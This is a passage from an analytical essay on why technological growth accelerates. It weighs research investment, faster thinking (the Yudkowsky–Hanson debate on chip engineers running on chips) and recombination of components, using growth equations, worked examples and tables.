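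At constant thinking speed, ten doublings would take 180 months, or 15 years. If 10% of the original doubling time is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, they take a little over four years. Each doubling takes at least 1.8 months, so infinitely many can't fit into a finite time. Growth accelerates at first and then settles into an exponential ten times as fast as the old one. With 50% waiting, it settles at only twice the old rate.

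The result changes if the waiting time shrinks too. If each doubling of chip speed also cut the waiting time by a tenth, the waits would be 1.8 months, then 1.62, then about 1.46, and their total would never exceed 18 months. Thinking would take another 32.4 months, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 50 months. The waiting time can shrink more slowly than the thinking time, but each doubling has to cut it by at least some fixed percentage.

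Instruments and robots have improved more slowly than computers and, Yudkowsky agrees, would soon hold up very fast researchers. Particle physicists already wait for accelerators. He writes that astronomers whose brains ran twice as fast would mostly become "twice as frustrated about telescope time".

But he doubts that most research is like this. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their instruments' time, whereas most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep. If equipment were the bottleneck, these laboratories would keep it running overnight. This is a good argument for a modest speed-up but has little bearing on a large one. A laboratory that is open 40 hours a week could use its equipment only about four times as much before it ran around the clock. Further gains would need faster or more numerous instruments. Some experiments also already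 continue overnight, since cells keep growing after the staff go home.

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so it offers a possible test of whether slow experiments are the main thing holding back other sciences. If they are, we might expect mathematics to have advanced much faster than those sciences. Yudkowsky asks whether it has but leaves the question open, and it isn't clear how anyone would compare progress in mathematics with progress in a field like medicine.

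Yudkowsky also argues that people have had little reason to build very fast instruments, because the humans using them would have thought too slowly to benefit. Once instruments became the bottleneck, investment would move to them. In the meantime, fast-thinking researchers could plan their experiments more carefully and extract more from existing data. But building equipment takes longer than rewriting software, and he accepts that this could delay rapid progress.

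A lack of ideas causes a different kind of delay. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines that chip technology gets stuck until engineers have worked on it for another ten years. Engineers who ran 64 times as fast would finish those ten years of work in less than two calendar months. This works only if their sensors and robots are also 64 times as fast, as the essay assumes.

### Engineers who already use computers

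Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky, objected that chip engineers have used computers for decades. Better chips already help them design better chips, and the result has been Moore's law. He saw this feedback as part of the historical trend, so there is no reason to expect growth to depart from it.

Yudkowsky wrote *Sustained Strong Recursion* in reply. He asks what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology. He guesses that the next generation of chips might take 17 months instead of 18, because faster computers would speed up only part of the engineers' work. If the engineers themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead, they would do everything 64 times as fast.

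The disagreement can be reduced to one number, e, the percentage by which chip research speeds up when computers get 1% faster and people do the thinking. Ten years of Moore's law makes computers about a hundred times as fast. If this shortened the design time from 18 months to 17, e would be about 0.01, and if it shortened it to 1.8 months, which Yudkowsky considers far too large a reduction, e would be 0.5.

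Tyler's objection weakens the original calculation. If chip progress was exponential with the help of faster computers included, its exponent without that help would have been 1 − e. Running the whole research process on the chips adds 1, giving 2 − e. With e at 0.01, the equation still reaches infinity in about 26 months. With e at 0.5, it takes 52 months. The acceleration disappears only if e is 1, which would mean that giving today's engineers computers twice as fast halves the time they need for the next chip.

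Nobody in the exchange had measured e. One commenter argued that engineers couldn't simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware at all. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together for a small part of its income, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. Hanson complained that the model was "extremely stark" and left out the standard elements of growth theory.

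One of those ingredients is the research workforce, which grew while Moore's law held. *Sustained Strong Recursion* avoids the issue by running the whole economy on the chips, including customers and investors, so that everything keeps growing at its old pace in experienced time. If only the engineers ran on the chips and their number stopped growing, progress would depend on φ. Jones's estimate of φ for computer chips was 0.8. Adding 1 for thinking speed gives an exponent of 1.8, and the equation reaches infinity after about 32 months. His rough estimate for the US economy was −2. Adding 1 gives −1, so growth would slow down even if thinking speed rose in step with technology. The argument works only if φ is above 0, so it is much stronger for chips than for technology in general.

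Hanson had already raised two historical objections in a mailing-list discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He argued that progress sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years while brain speed stayed the same, and that processors became vastly faster during the 20th century without much increase in the rate of progress. The first objection shows that growth can accelerate without faster thinking, though faster thinking might still accelerate it further. The second counts more against the view that progress directly follows processor speed. Hal Finney replied that computers might still have been too small a part of all the thinking in the world to matter much, which would mean that e was small.

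### Whether growth would be merely exponential

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued more generally against runaway growth in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. He saw no theoretical basis for expecting a literal infinity, and said that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment, pointing out that the annual population growth rate had once risen from 0.001% to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%.

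Few people on the other side expected a real infinity. Solomonoff and Chalmers said the equations would fail before growth became infinite, and Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares his "singularity" to the edge of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can't easily see. Growth can accelerate for a while without ever reaching infinity, as it does with 10% waiting, but Felten's next post treats exponential growth as the obvious alternative once faster-than-exponential growth is ruled out.

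The second post also compares machine design to chess. CITP's chart shows that chess programs gained Elo points at a steady rate for more than 30 years while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If intelligence likewise improves each year only in proportion to its own logarithm, it will grow roughly as T log T over T years, barely faster than a straight line. Felten thinks such diminishing returns are quite plausible for machine design.

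This objection is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against a speed explosion. It depends on measuring chess programs in Elo points instead of computing efficiency. Speed has a more natural unit, the amount of thinking done per calendar month. The historical record also already includes the diminishing returns to thinking about chips. Chip speed rose exponentially as engineers put in more working time, even though the problems got harder, with help from growing staffs and better tools. Engineers who thought faster would put in the same working time sooner, so long as their experiments kept up.

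Felten also notes that computing power has increased about ten-billion-fold but human life has changed far less, because computing is hard to turn into things people value, such as better health. Faster chip design would therefore not imply equally fast progress in medicine or total factor productivity.

### A single speed-up

By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer thought hardware speed was very likely to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more. He also thought an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chip factories, which take a long time to build. And although manufacturers were still fitting more transistors on each chip, the speed at which a processor performs one step after another had hardly improved since 2004.

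He still expected very fast thinking to arrive eventually, because processors are already so much faster than neurons. An early AI might waste many steps on each thought, so better algorithms could make it much faster, though perhaps such a speedup could happen only once.

The extra growth from a single speed-up fades, as it does after the one-off doubling of researchers in Jones's model, unless the rest of the feedback is strong enough to sustain it. If every researcher in that example suddenly worked a thousand times as fast and never had to wait for anything, growth would jump a thousandfold and then return to 2% a year. Technology would end up about 32 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

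## The case for a larger pool of components

In 1922, the sociologist William Ogburn argued that inventions multiply because each one adds to the stock from which people make others. Nobody could have invented the streetcar during the last ice age, however clever they were, because they had no wheels, metals or electric power. Ogburn thought it highly probable that someone would combine boats and steam engines once both existed.

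This could explain why technology sped up while people's brains stayed about the same. By the chronology Ogburn used, the early stages of stone toolmaking lasted about 25,000 years each, but by his own time technology changed noticeably within decades. Human skulls had evolved little or not at all since the last ice age. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he treated mental ability as nearly constant and thought the accumulated stock of inventions was more fundamental than ability or demand, partly because several people so often made the same invention independently.

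Ogburn compared the growth of technology to compound interest, in which a larger sum earns more interest at the same rate. He meant the comparison only as a rough one, because people abandon some inventions and a few, like the steam engine, lead to far more new ones than others do. *Social Change*, an early review of his theory, describes the resulting growth as irregular but "fairly geometrical". Geometrical growth is exponential, so the comparison doesn't by itself explain acceleration, which would also require a larger stock of inventions to raise the percentage growth rate. That can happen if new inventions come from combinations of existing ones.

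### Inventions made from pairs

Suppose that every new item combines two existing ones, and that a fixed share of all pairs leads to something new each year. If M is the number of items, the number of pairs is roughly proportional to M², so:

dM/dt = aM²

Dividing by M gives a growth rate of aM, which rises as the pool gets larger. Take M = 100 and a = 0.0001 a year. The 100 items form 4,950 pairs, which yield one new item a year, so growth starts at 1%. The solution is:

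M = 100/(1 − t/100)

This is the hyperbolic curve from the opening table. Growth reaches 2% after 50 years, when there are 200 items, and the equation gives an infinite number of items after 100 years.

In the idea production function, this is φ = 2 with constant research effort. If every invention needed three components, φ would be 3, and the level of technology in the equation would reach infinity after 50 years, starting from the same growth rate of 1% a year. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) also considers exponents between 1 and 2, for cases in which only some pairs can interact.

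The model therefore produces acceleration without more researchers or faster thinking. But it assumes that *a* stays constant, so each time the pool doubles, the same number of inventors must somehow find the good pairs among four times as many.

### The theory of the adjacent possible

Many inventions have more than two parts. The theory of the adjacent possible, or TAP, allows for combinations of any size. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that could come next, given what exists now. For example, the space shuttle could not have come before rockets. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, credit the theory's equation to a 2018 paper by the economist Roger Koppl and others. With a term for lost items, it reads:

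M_{t+1} = (1 − μ)M_t + Σ α_i C(M_t, i), summed over i = 1, 2, …, M_t

- M_t is the number of items at step t, and M_{t+1} is the number one step later.
- μ is the share of items that disappear in each step, so (1 − μ)M_t is what remains of the old pool.
- C(M_t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from the pool. For example, ten items give 120 triples.
- α_i is the share of those choices that produce a new item in one step. It falls as i rises, because it is harder to make many things work together.
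- The sum adds up the new items from combinations of every size. The term for i = 1 covers improvements to a single item.

In an example from Steel and colleagues, the pool starts with ten items and loses none. They set α_i to 0.01^i, so each extra component makes success a hundred times less likely. The pool gains 1.01^M − 1 items per unit of time on average. The values in the table come from their formulas.

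| Items in the pool | New items per unit of time | Growth rate | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 242 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 1.3% | 95 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 47 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 3.2% | 15 |
| 500 | 144 | 29% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 20,958 | 2,096% | 0.005 |

The pool spends more than half of the 242 time units growing from ten items to 50. Combinations contribute little at this stage. When the pool has ten items, about 96% of new items come from improvements to single items. But combinations multiply faster than the pool, so there are eventually enough of them to make up for their low chance of success. Growth stays nearly flat until then and explodes soon afterwards. The explosion doesn't depend on inventions with hundreds of parts. When Steel and colleagues simulated the model with at most four components per invention, the explosion came after about 250 time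 units instead of 242.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, explain the explosion another way. Suppose combinations of every size have the same chance of success. Each new item then at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because every old combination can appear with or without it, so the wait for the next item falls by at least half. If the first new item takes 100 years, the second takes at most 50, the third at most 25, and the whole infinite series takes no more than 200 years.

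In the most extreme case, every combination of two or more items succeeds at every step. A pool of two items then grows to three, seven, 127 and about 10^38. Part of this growth is double counting, because the equation creates the same combinations again at each step. When Cortês and colleagues remove the duplicates, the pool still reaches about 6 × 10^17 items in four steps.

These numbers are huge but finite. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) point out that the infinity appears only when time is continuous rather than divided into separate steps. They warn against using fitted values of the continuous model for long-term predictions.

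Cortês and colleagues also describe a version of the model that would be very hard to recognise before growth explodes. Improvements to single items make the pool grow by 1% a step, while each larger combination has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. The pool grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 200 steps, then explodes at around step 210, when it contains only about 17 items. They note that the earlier curve gives essentially no warning. Two centuries of steady growth would therefore neither refute nor support the model, because an economy in which combinations never took over would have the same record.

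### Lost and outdated components

Losing items can stop the explosion, but only if the losses are large enough from the start. In the pairwise example, growth starts at 1% a year. If 0.5% of items disappear each year, the number of items in the equation reaches infinity after 139 years instead of 100. At 0.9%, it takes 256 years. At 1.1%, the pool shrinks, which leaves fewer pairs, so it shrinks further and eventually dies out. At exactly 1%, the pool stays at 100 items, but any small disturbance makes it either explode or die out.

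Chance matters a great deal while the pool is small. Steel and colleagues ran their ten-item example ten times with a loss rate of 1% per step, nearly equal to the initial growth rate. The pool exploded in seven runs and died out in three. Once the pool reached about 100 items, it soon exploded.

Losses on this scale are unlikely to restrain modern technology. People can stop using something without forgetting how to make it, and Ogburn thought knowledge disappeared from the world as a whole much less often than from any one place.

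Ageing is a more serious obstacle, because an old invention can survive and still be useless for making new ones. Solé and colleagues examine two kinds of ageing. In the first, inventions become less useful with age but never entirely useless. The growth exponent is k(1 − γ), where k is the number of components per invention and γ measures how fast they age. If each invention combines two components, γ = 0.25 gives an exponent of 1.5, and the pool still explodes. With γ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so growth is exponential, and with faster ageing it is slower than exponential. An explosion requires k to be greater than 1/(1 − γ), so the pool can still explode under faster ageing if each invention combines more components.

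In the second kind, each new invention reduces the usefulness of every older one by a fixed percentage. Growth looks hyperbolic at first, but the number of components still worth combining approaches a ceiling. For example, if only the latest 1,000 inventions were usable, they would always form 499,500 pairs, however many older inventions existed. The total number of inventions would then rise by the same amount each year, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

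This result depends on measuring age by the number of later inventions. If inventions instead went out of date after 30 years, an explosion would still be possible, because each 30-year period could produce more inventions than the last.

### Stepping stones and design ideas

In these equations, every item is an equally good component. The economist Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak (2006) built a more concrete model in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*. They started with one electronic component, a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and a list of useful tasks, ranging from simple logical operations to adding large binary numbers. At each step, the program wired together a few randomly chosen components and checked whether the result performed any task on the list, or performed one more efficiently than an existing circuit.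 Successful circuits could then be used as components in later ones.

Over 250,000 steps, the program found some complicated circuits. In some runs, these included one that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A blind search would have had almost no chance of finding it, because a circuit with 16 inputs and 9 outputs can assign outputs to inputs in about 10^177,554 ways. But the program could build it from a simpler circuit, the full adder, which adds three binary digits and takes nine NAND gates. Eight full adders in a chain can add the two numbers, so an inventor who already has the full adder needs eight parts instead of 72 gates. When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate tasks from the list, the program failed to find the complex circuits that depended on them.

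This is good evidence that components can matter for reasons other than their number. A larger stock of components made each attempt more likely to produce something complex, but it didn't increase the number of attempts per step, because the program tried combinations at a steady pace. However, Arthur and Polak chose the useful tasks in advance, and testing a circuit on a computer is far easier than testing a new drug or aircraft.

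The engineers Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee wanted to explain why many technologies improve exponentially, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. They modelled combinations of design ideas instead of physical parts. An idea such as guiding light along a glass fibre can be useful in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting, so inventors in one field can borrow it from another.

In their model, each idea takes part in an average of one attempted combination per step. Each attempt uses two ideas, so there are half as many attempts as ideas. If a quarter of attempts succeed, the pool grows by 12.5% per step, a continuous rate of about 11.8%. Growth is exponential because the number of attempts rises in proportion to the size of the pool. In the pairwise model, the number of attempts rises with the square of the pool's size, since every item can combine with every other item in a single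 step.

The possibilities can also run out. Basnet and Magee do not let an invention use the same basic idea twice, so n basic ideas allow at most 2^n − 1 designs. That is 31 designs for five basic ideas, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for 20. Without new basic ideas, the pool grows exponentially and then levels off.

New basic ideas come from science, which needs instruments that inventors make. In one simulation, the pool started with five basic ideas and received a new one each time scientific understanding tripled. Growth repeatedly stopped when the combinations ran out and then restarted, averaging only about 5.5% per step. When understanding had to increase fivefold before each new idea, growth averaged 4%.

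Some technologies benefit more than others from the common pool. Basnet and Magee calculate a technology's rate of improvement by dividing the pool's growth rate by d, the number of parts that a change to one part affects, and multiplying the result by A, which measures how strongly performance responds to a design variable such as size. An engine's power per unit of volume rises roughly in proportion to its size, so A is about 1. Computations per unit of volume rise at least with the cube of the reduction in chip feature size, so A is 3 or more. If d were 2 for both and one step counted as a year, an 11.8% growth rate for ideas would improve engines by 5.9% a year and computing by 17.7%.

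This explains how technologies that draw on the same ideas can improve at different steady rates. But the model assumes that the number of attempts grows as fast as the number of ideas, which requires someone to make more attempts as ideas accumulate.

### More combinations than people can test

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) focuses on the cost of these attempts. In his model, pairs of existing ideas form possible new ones, as in the pairwise model, but each needs research before anyone can use it. The number of possibilities eventually grows faster than any exponentially growing research budget. From then on, the money available to develop new ideas limits their growth.

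Suppose a country can test 1,000 pairs of ideas a year and one pair in 100 works, so it gains ten new ideas a year. If its pool holds 100 ideas, the pool grows by 10% a year. With 1,000 ideas, the country has 499,500 pairs to choose from, but it still gains only ten ideas a year, and growth falls to 1%. The extra pairs don't help because the country already had more than it could test.

If new ideas make the country richer, it can afford more tests. In Weitzman's model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on developing ideas, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as the number of ideas. Growth therefore settles at a constant rate. In the example, ten tests a year for every idea in the pool would sustain 10% growth indefinitely. The direct effect of existing ideas on discovery falls to zero, but the extra spending they make possible adds 1, so the total feedback exponent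 is exactly 1.

In Weitzman's argument, lasting growth ultimately depends on investment. Components are still important at an early stage, when people have few ideas and enough resources to explore most of the combinations. Growth could accelerate during that stage, then become steady once the capacity for testing limits it.

A defender of the component view can reply that some inventions make testing cheaper. Computer simulations can replace some experiments, and a good theory can rule out thousands of combinations without testing them. If each 1% increase in ideas also allowed 1% more tests for the same money, the total feedback exponent would rise from 1 to 2 and growth would accelerate again. Weitzman's limit therefore doesn't hold if the cost of testing keeps falling fast enough.

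Resource limits can also make invention rise and fall in cycles, or collapse. *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (Andrecut, 2023) models inventions that use up a resource, such as energy or human capital, which then regrows. When the resource regrows quickly, invention starts slowly, takes off and levels off. When it regrows half as fast, invention depletes it and slows down, then speeds up again once the resource recovers, in a repeating cycle. When it regrows more slowly still, invention collapses after a brief rise. These are simulations with illustrative numbers, so they don't indicate which outcome is likely for a real economy.

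### The best of very many recipes

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) derives steady growth even when researchers can evaluate every combination. He treats a technology as a recipe made from some set of ingredients. N ingredients allow about 2^N recipes, since each can be included or left out. Most recipes are poor, as in Akerlof's example of chicken ice cream. People use only the best, so the number of recipes matters less than how much the best one improves.

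The answer depends on how rare very good recipes are. Suppose that quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1:

1. The probability that a recipe's quality exceeds x is e^(−x).
2. Among K recipes, the expected number better than x is K × e^(−x).
3. The best recipe is roughly at the level that only one recipe is expected to exceed, where K × e^(−x) = 1. This gives x = ln K.
4. Since K is 2^N, the best quality is about N × ln 2, or 0.69N.

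The logarithm in the third step cancels the exponential growth in the number of recipes.

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 55.5 |

Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe, so if the number grows by 2% a year, quality does too. In Jones's model, researchers add the ingredients, so long-run growth again depends on how fast the research workforce grows.

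With an exponential distribution of quality, growth fades unless the number of possible recipes rises combinatorially with the number of ingredients. If recipes could contain only two ingredients, K would be about N²/2, and doubling N would add only about 1.4 to the quality of the best recipe, however good it already was. Even exponential growth in ingredients would then produce only linear improvement.

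The result is different if excellent recipes are more common. Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that quality exceeds x falls as a power of x, such as 1/x², instead of exponentially. With 1/x², the best of 2^N recipes has a quality of about 2^(N/2), which is 32 with ten ingredients, 1,024 with 20 and more than a million with 40. If the number of ingredients grew exponentially, technology would accelerate sharply. Steady growth in rich countries fits the thinner exponential tail better, but this evidence is indirect because nobody can count the ingredients or observe the quality of untried recipes.

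Another difference is that TAP counts items, while Jones's model measures how good the best one is, which is closer to productivity. A country could invent thousands of new breakfast cereals without getting much richer, so the number of products can explode while economic growth stays steady.

Jones's argument is weaker against Ogburn's original idea, in which successful inventions become ingredients themselves. If the number of ingredients followed the pairwise model, the quality of the best recipe would also explode. But an explosion seems less likely if only recipes that beat all previous ones join the pool. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and doubling the number of random draws produces 0.69 new records on average, whatever the distribution and however large the pool. With three separate uses for recipes, each with its own record, a new ingredient would lead to about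 two more. If every round of testing took the same time, the pool's growth would be exponential and self-sustaining. For the growth rate itself to keep rising, the number of uses would have to grow along with the pool.

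## Where the three explanations make different predictions

To compare the three explanations, it helps to have one equation that contains them all. The idea production function already includes researchers and existing technology, so it only needs cognitive speed, s:

dA/dt = δ s N^λ A^φ

For today's researchers, s is 1. None of the economists and forecasters discussed so far uses exactly this equation, but it combines standard forms and shows which numbers they would have to agree on to settle the argument.

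### Why speed and numbers have different exponents

If everything involved in research happened twice as fast, including experiments and deliveries, each calendar year would contain two years of research. The rate of discovery would therefore double, regardless of how much researchers duplicated one another's work. This is why s has an exponent of 1, while N has the exponent λ.

The exponent on s is smaller if research includes waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. If such waiting takes up 10% of a year-long project, doubling thinking speed cuts the project to 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55 years, so the rate of discovery rises by 82% instead of 100%. The exponent also falls as thinking gets faster, from 0.9 at today's speed to about 0.47 at ten times that speed and 0.08 at a hundred times, because researchers then spend most of their time waiting.

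Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether to treat thinking speed separately from the number of researchers. Hanson defended the usual practice of starting with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and thinking speed. Yudkowsky replied that someone with computers a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many, or do some of both, and would choose whatever worked best. In the combined equation, using all the computing power for speed multiplies discovery by 100 if nothing has to wait, while using it all for more researchers multiplies discovery by 100^λ, which is 10 if λ is 0.5. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research.

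### Adding up the feedback

Technology can also affect the number of researchers and how fast they think. Let N grow as A^η, so that 1% more technology brings η% more researchers, and let s grow as A^θ. Substituting these into the equation gives:

dA/dt ∝ A^θ × A^(λη) × A^φ = A^(φ + λη + θ)

The total feedback exponent is therefore φ + λη + θ, and growth accelerates by itself if the sum is above 1. If part of research has to wait, θ contributes less, because the exponent on s is below 1.

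Each view puts most of the weight on a different term:

- On the research-investment view, it is λη. Technology makes society larger or richer, which pays for more researchers.
- On the thinking-speed view, it is θ, which has been roughly zero throughout history but would be 1 if A measured chip speed and the researchers ran on the chips.
- On the component view, it is φ, because existing technologies are the parts of new ones.

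The three explanations can all be true at once. If φ = 0.2, λη = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, the total is 1.1, and removing any one of the three would bring it below 1. The acceleration would then depend on all three, so no single one would be the real cause.

The component view is the hardest to test because φ combines the benefit of having more components with the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. If components contributed 2 and difficulty subtracted 1.5, φ would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if components contributed 0.5 and problems never got harder. A low or even negative φ therefore counts against the claim that components alone make growth accelerate, but components could still be important.

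### How different causes produce the same trend

Imagine two economies in which the number of researchers has always grown by 4% a year and thinking speed has never changed. In the "hard problems" economy, researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), but each discovery makes the next one harder (φ = −1). In the "duplicated work" economy, researchers duplicate a great deal (λ = 0.25), but past discoveries help them (φ = 0.5). By Jones's formula for steady growth, λn/(1−φ), technology grows by 2% a year in both:

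- Hard problems: 1 × 4% / 2 = 2%
- Duplicated work: 0.25 × 4% / 0.5 = 2%

Even with a thousand years of perfect data on this steady growth, we couldn't tell the two apart. But they predict different responses when something changes. The gains in the table are relative to the level technology would have reached without the change.

| | Hard problems | Duplicated work |
|---|---|---|
| **The number of researchers suddenly doubles** | | |
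| Growth immediately afterwards | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Gain after 25 years | 28% | 9% |
| Eventual gain | 41% | 41% |
| **All research suddenly runs twice as fast** | | |
| Growth immediately afterwards | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Gain after 25 years | 28% | 49% |
| Eventual gain | 41% | 300% |
| **The number of researchers stops growing** | | |
| Growth after 50 years | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Doubling the number of researchers eventually has the same effect in both economies, because that effect depends only on λ/(1−φ), which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to research. As with the earlier US figures, we can determine only this ratio from a steady trend. The eventual effect of faster thinking depends instead on 1/(1−φ), which we can't determine from the trend.

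The same problem affects forecasts based on real data. For the US, the ratio was about 0.27. If the only feedback were through the number of researchers, growth would accelerate by itself only if 1% more technology brought at least 3.7% more researchers. This threshold is the same for any λ and φ that give that ratio. If the only feedback were through thinking speed, 1% more technology would have to make researchers at least 3.7% faster if λ is 1, but only 0.7% faster if λ is 0.2. We can therefore learn much more from US history about the effects of hiring researchers than about the effects of speeding them up.

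Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem in their model of AI research by combining human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into one quantity of research effort. They can then apply the record of human research to AI, but this method could underestimate AI's effect if λ is well below 1 and AI mainly makes research faster.

The two imaginary economies had identical growth, but they would diverge if their researchers started to run on computers whose speed rose in proportion to technology (θ = 1) and the number of researchers stopped growing. The total feedback exponent would be −1 + 1 = 0 with hard problems and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 with duplicated work. After a century, technology in the hard-problems economy would be three times as advanced as at the time of the change, while the equation would give an infinite level of technology in the duplicated-work economy.

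Accelerating growth can be just as ambiguous. If technology grew hyperbolically with a total exponent of 2, and the number of researchers rose in proportion to the level of technology, φ and λ might both be 1, or φ might be 1.8 and λ 0.2. If the number of researchers then stopped rising, the growth rate would become constant if φ were 1 but keep rising if φ were 1.8.

Yudkowsky similarly pointed out that the same Moore's law data could mean that computing improves with calendar time, with investment in factories and research, or with the amount of thinking engineers do. His 2013 paper also suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected. In that case, the smoothness of the curve would partly reflect Intel's budgeting and might hide large changes in how hard chips were to improve.

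He had the same objection to growth models in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If such a model predicts only that there are more ideas than people can explore, then a good fit to history supports only that claim, because any other account that predicts this surplus would fit equally well.

### What each view predicts

The next table shows what the purest version of each view predicts when one input changes and the others don't.

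| Change | Research investment | Thinking speed | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of researchers doubles | Discovery nearly doubles at first, then the extra growth fades | Discovery rises by much less than double, because steps that must happen in sequence take as long as before | Discovery rises slightly, as more people make the same inventions at the same time |
| Thinking speed doubles | About the same as doubling the number of researchers | Discovery nearly doubles, except where work has to wait | People find the next combinations sooner, but still wait for parts from other fields |
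| Researcher numbers and thinking speed stay fixed while components accumulate | Growth slows | Growth doesn't accelerate | Growth accelerates |
| A group loses access to other people's components but keeps its own researchers | It falls behind, but extra researchers can make up the loss | It falls behind, but faster thinkers could reinvent what is missing | Invention slows sharply, and extra researchers help little |

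Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Weitzman's model, for example, relies on combinations but predicts slower growth when researcher numbers and thinking speed stay fixed.

A sudden doubling of researchers would be particularly informative because it could reveal both λ and φ. The immediate jump in discovery depends on λ, and how quickly the extra growth then fades depends on φ. The jump would be harder to see in real data than in the equation, because new researchers need training and discoveries take time to affect productivity.

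The clearest test of the component view would be a period when components accumulated but the number of researchers stayed fixed. In practice, the two have mostly grown together.

Isolated groups are easier to find but harder to interpret, because a group that loses contact with the rest of the world loses the work of foreign researchers as well as their components. If a country with a tenth of the world's researchers suddenly had to rely on their work alone, but kept everything it already knew, its growth would fall from 2% to 0.2% with the hard-problems exponents and to 1.1% with the duplicated-work exponents. The investment view can therefore explain why isolated countries fall behind without giving components any special role. A better test would be a case where a few foreign components arrived and local people made new inventions with them before the number of local researchers could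 grow.

### Whether to extrapolate trends or model their causes

Nobody has yet observed researchers whose thinking speed doubled, so forecasts about them depend on how far we trust past trends. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more fundamentally about how far to trust those trends than about any single parameter.

Hanson takes what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting a case from the results of similar cases instead of from its details. Yudkowsky gives the example of Christmas shopping, where people tend to be far too optimistic about when they will finish, and planning the details makes them more so. The date they finished last year is a better guide. Hanson applied this approach to economic history by treating humans, farming and industry as earlier jumps in the growth rate and using them to estimate the size of the next one.

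His best argument is that it is "way too easy" to invent theories about things nobody has seen. Someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain the empty regions of the universe should first look for that matter nearby, where we can check. Similarly, he wanted a theory of faster or smarter minds to explain familiar cases of growth before anyone applied it to unfamiliar ones. He preferred ideas from growth theory because hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing them against data and one another.

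Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory in this way. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when something improves the process of invention itself, and gave sex, writing and science as examples. Hanson compared this with the record:

- Of five major events in the fossil record, perhaps two were improvements of this kind.
- Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little to help farmers. Hanson thought it more plausible that farming led to writing.
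- Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry instead depended on networks of specialists, which needed a larger and denser economy.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his examples. He suggested that farming fed more people, who could then invent more things, and eventually led to cities where people invented writing. Hanson asked why we should expect the next such improvement to cause a speed-up if earlier ones hadn't caused the past speed-ups. This is a good question, but the causes of the farming and industrial revolutions are too disputed to test either theory cleanly.

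Yudkowsky's best argument is the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. While the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the bank allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the old relationship changed. Lucas concluded that to predict a new policy's effects, economists should model the causes of people's behaviour, because a relationship observed under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

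In Yudkowsky's view, Moore's law has the same weakness. He would have extrapolated it from 2008 to 2015, when the engineers would still be human, but not to a time when engineers thought a million times as fast as humans do.

The outside view also requires choosing which past cases are similar. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman machines with earlier progress under Moore's law, while Hanson compared it with farming and industry. A commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. These comparisons give completely different forecasts, and choosing between them requires some theory of what causes growth. Yudkowsky also asked what well-tested idea could have predicted the effects of human intelligence before humans existed. Hanson admitted that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence. He also gave a probability of between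 a quarter and a half that the pattern of past jumps would not continue.

But rejecting a trend leaves open what will replace it. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to either improve very little or take off very quickly, because only a narrow range of conditions would produce a pace in between. Hanson compared this to a business plan based on many models of demand. In nearly all of them, the investor either loses a million dollars or makes billions in profit, so investing looks worthwhile even if the chance of success is only 0.1%. But very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models predict success. He added that growth theory includes many mutually reinforcing processes, such as larger populations producing more innovations, but few things grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long.

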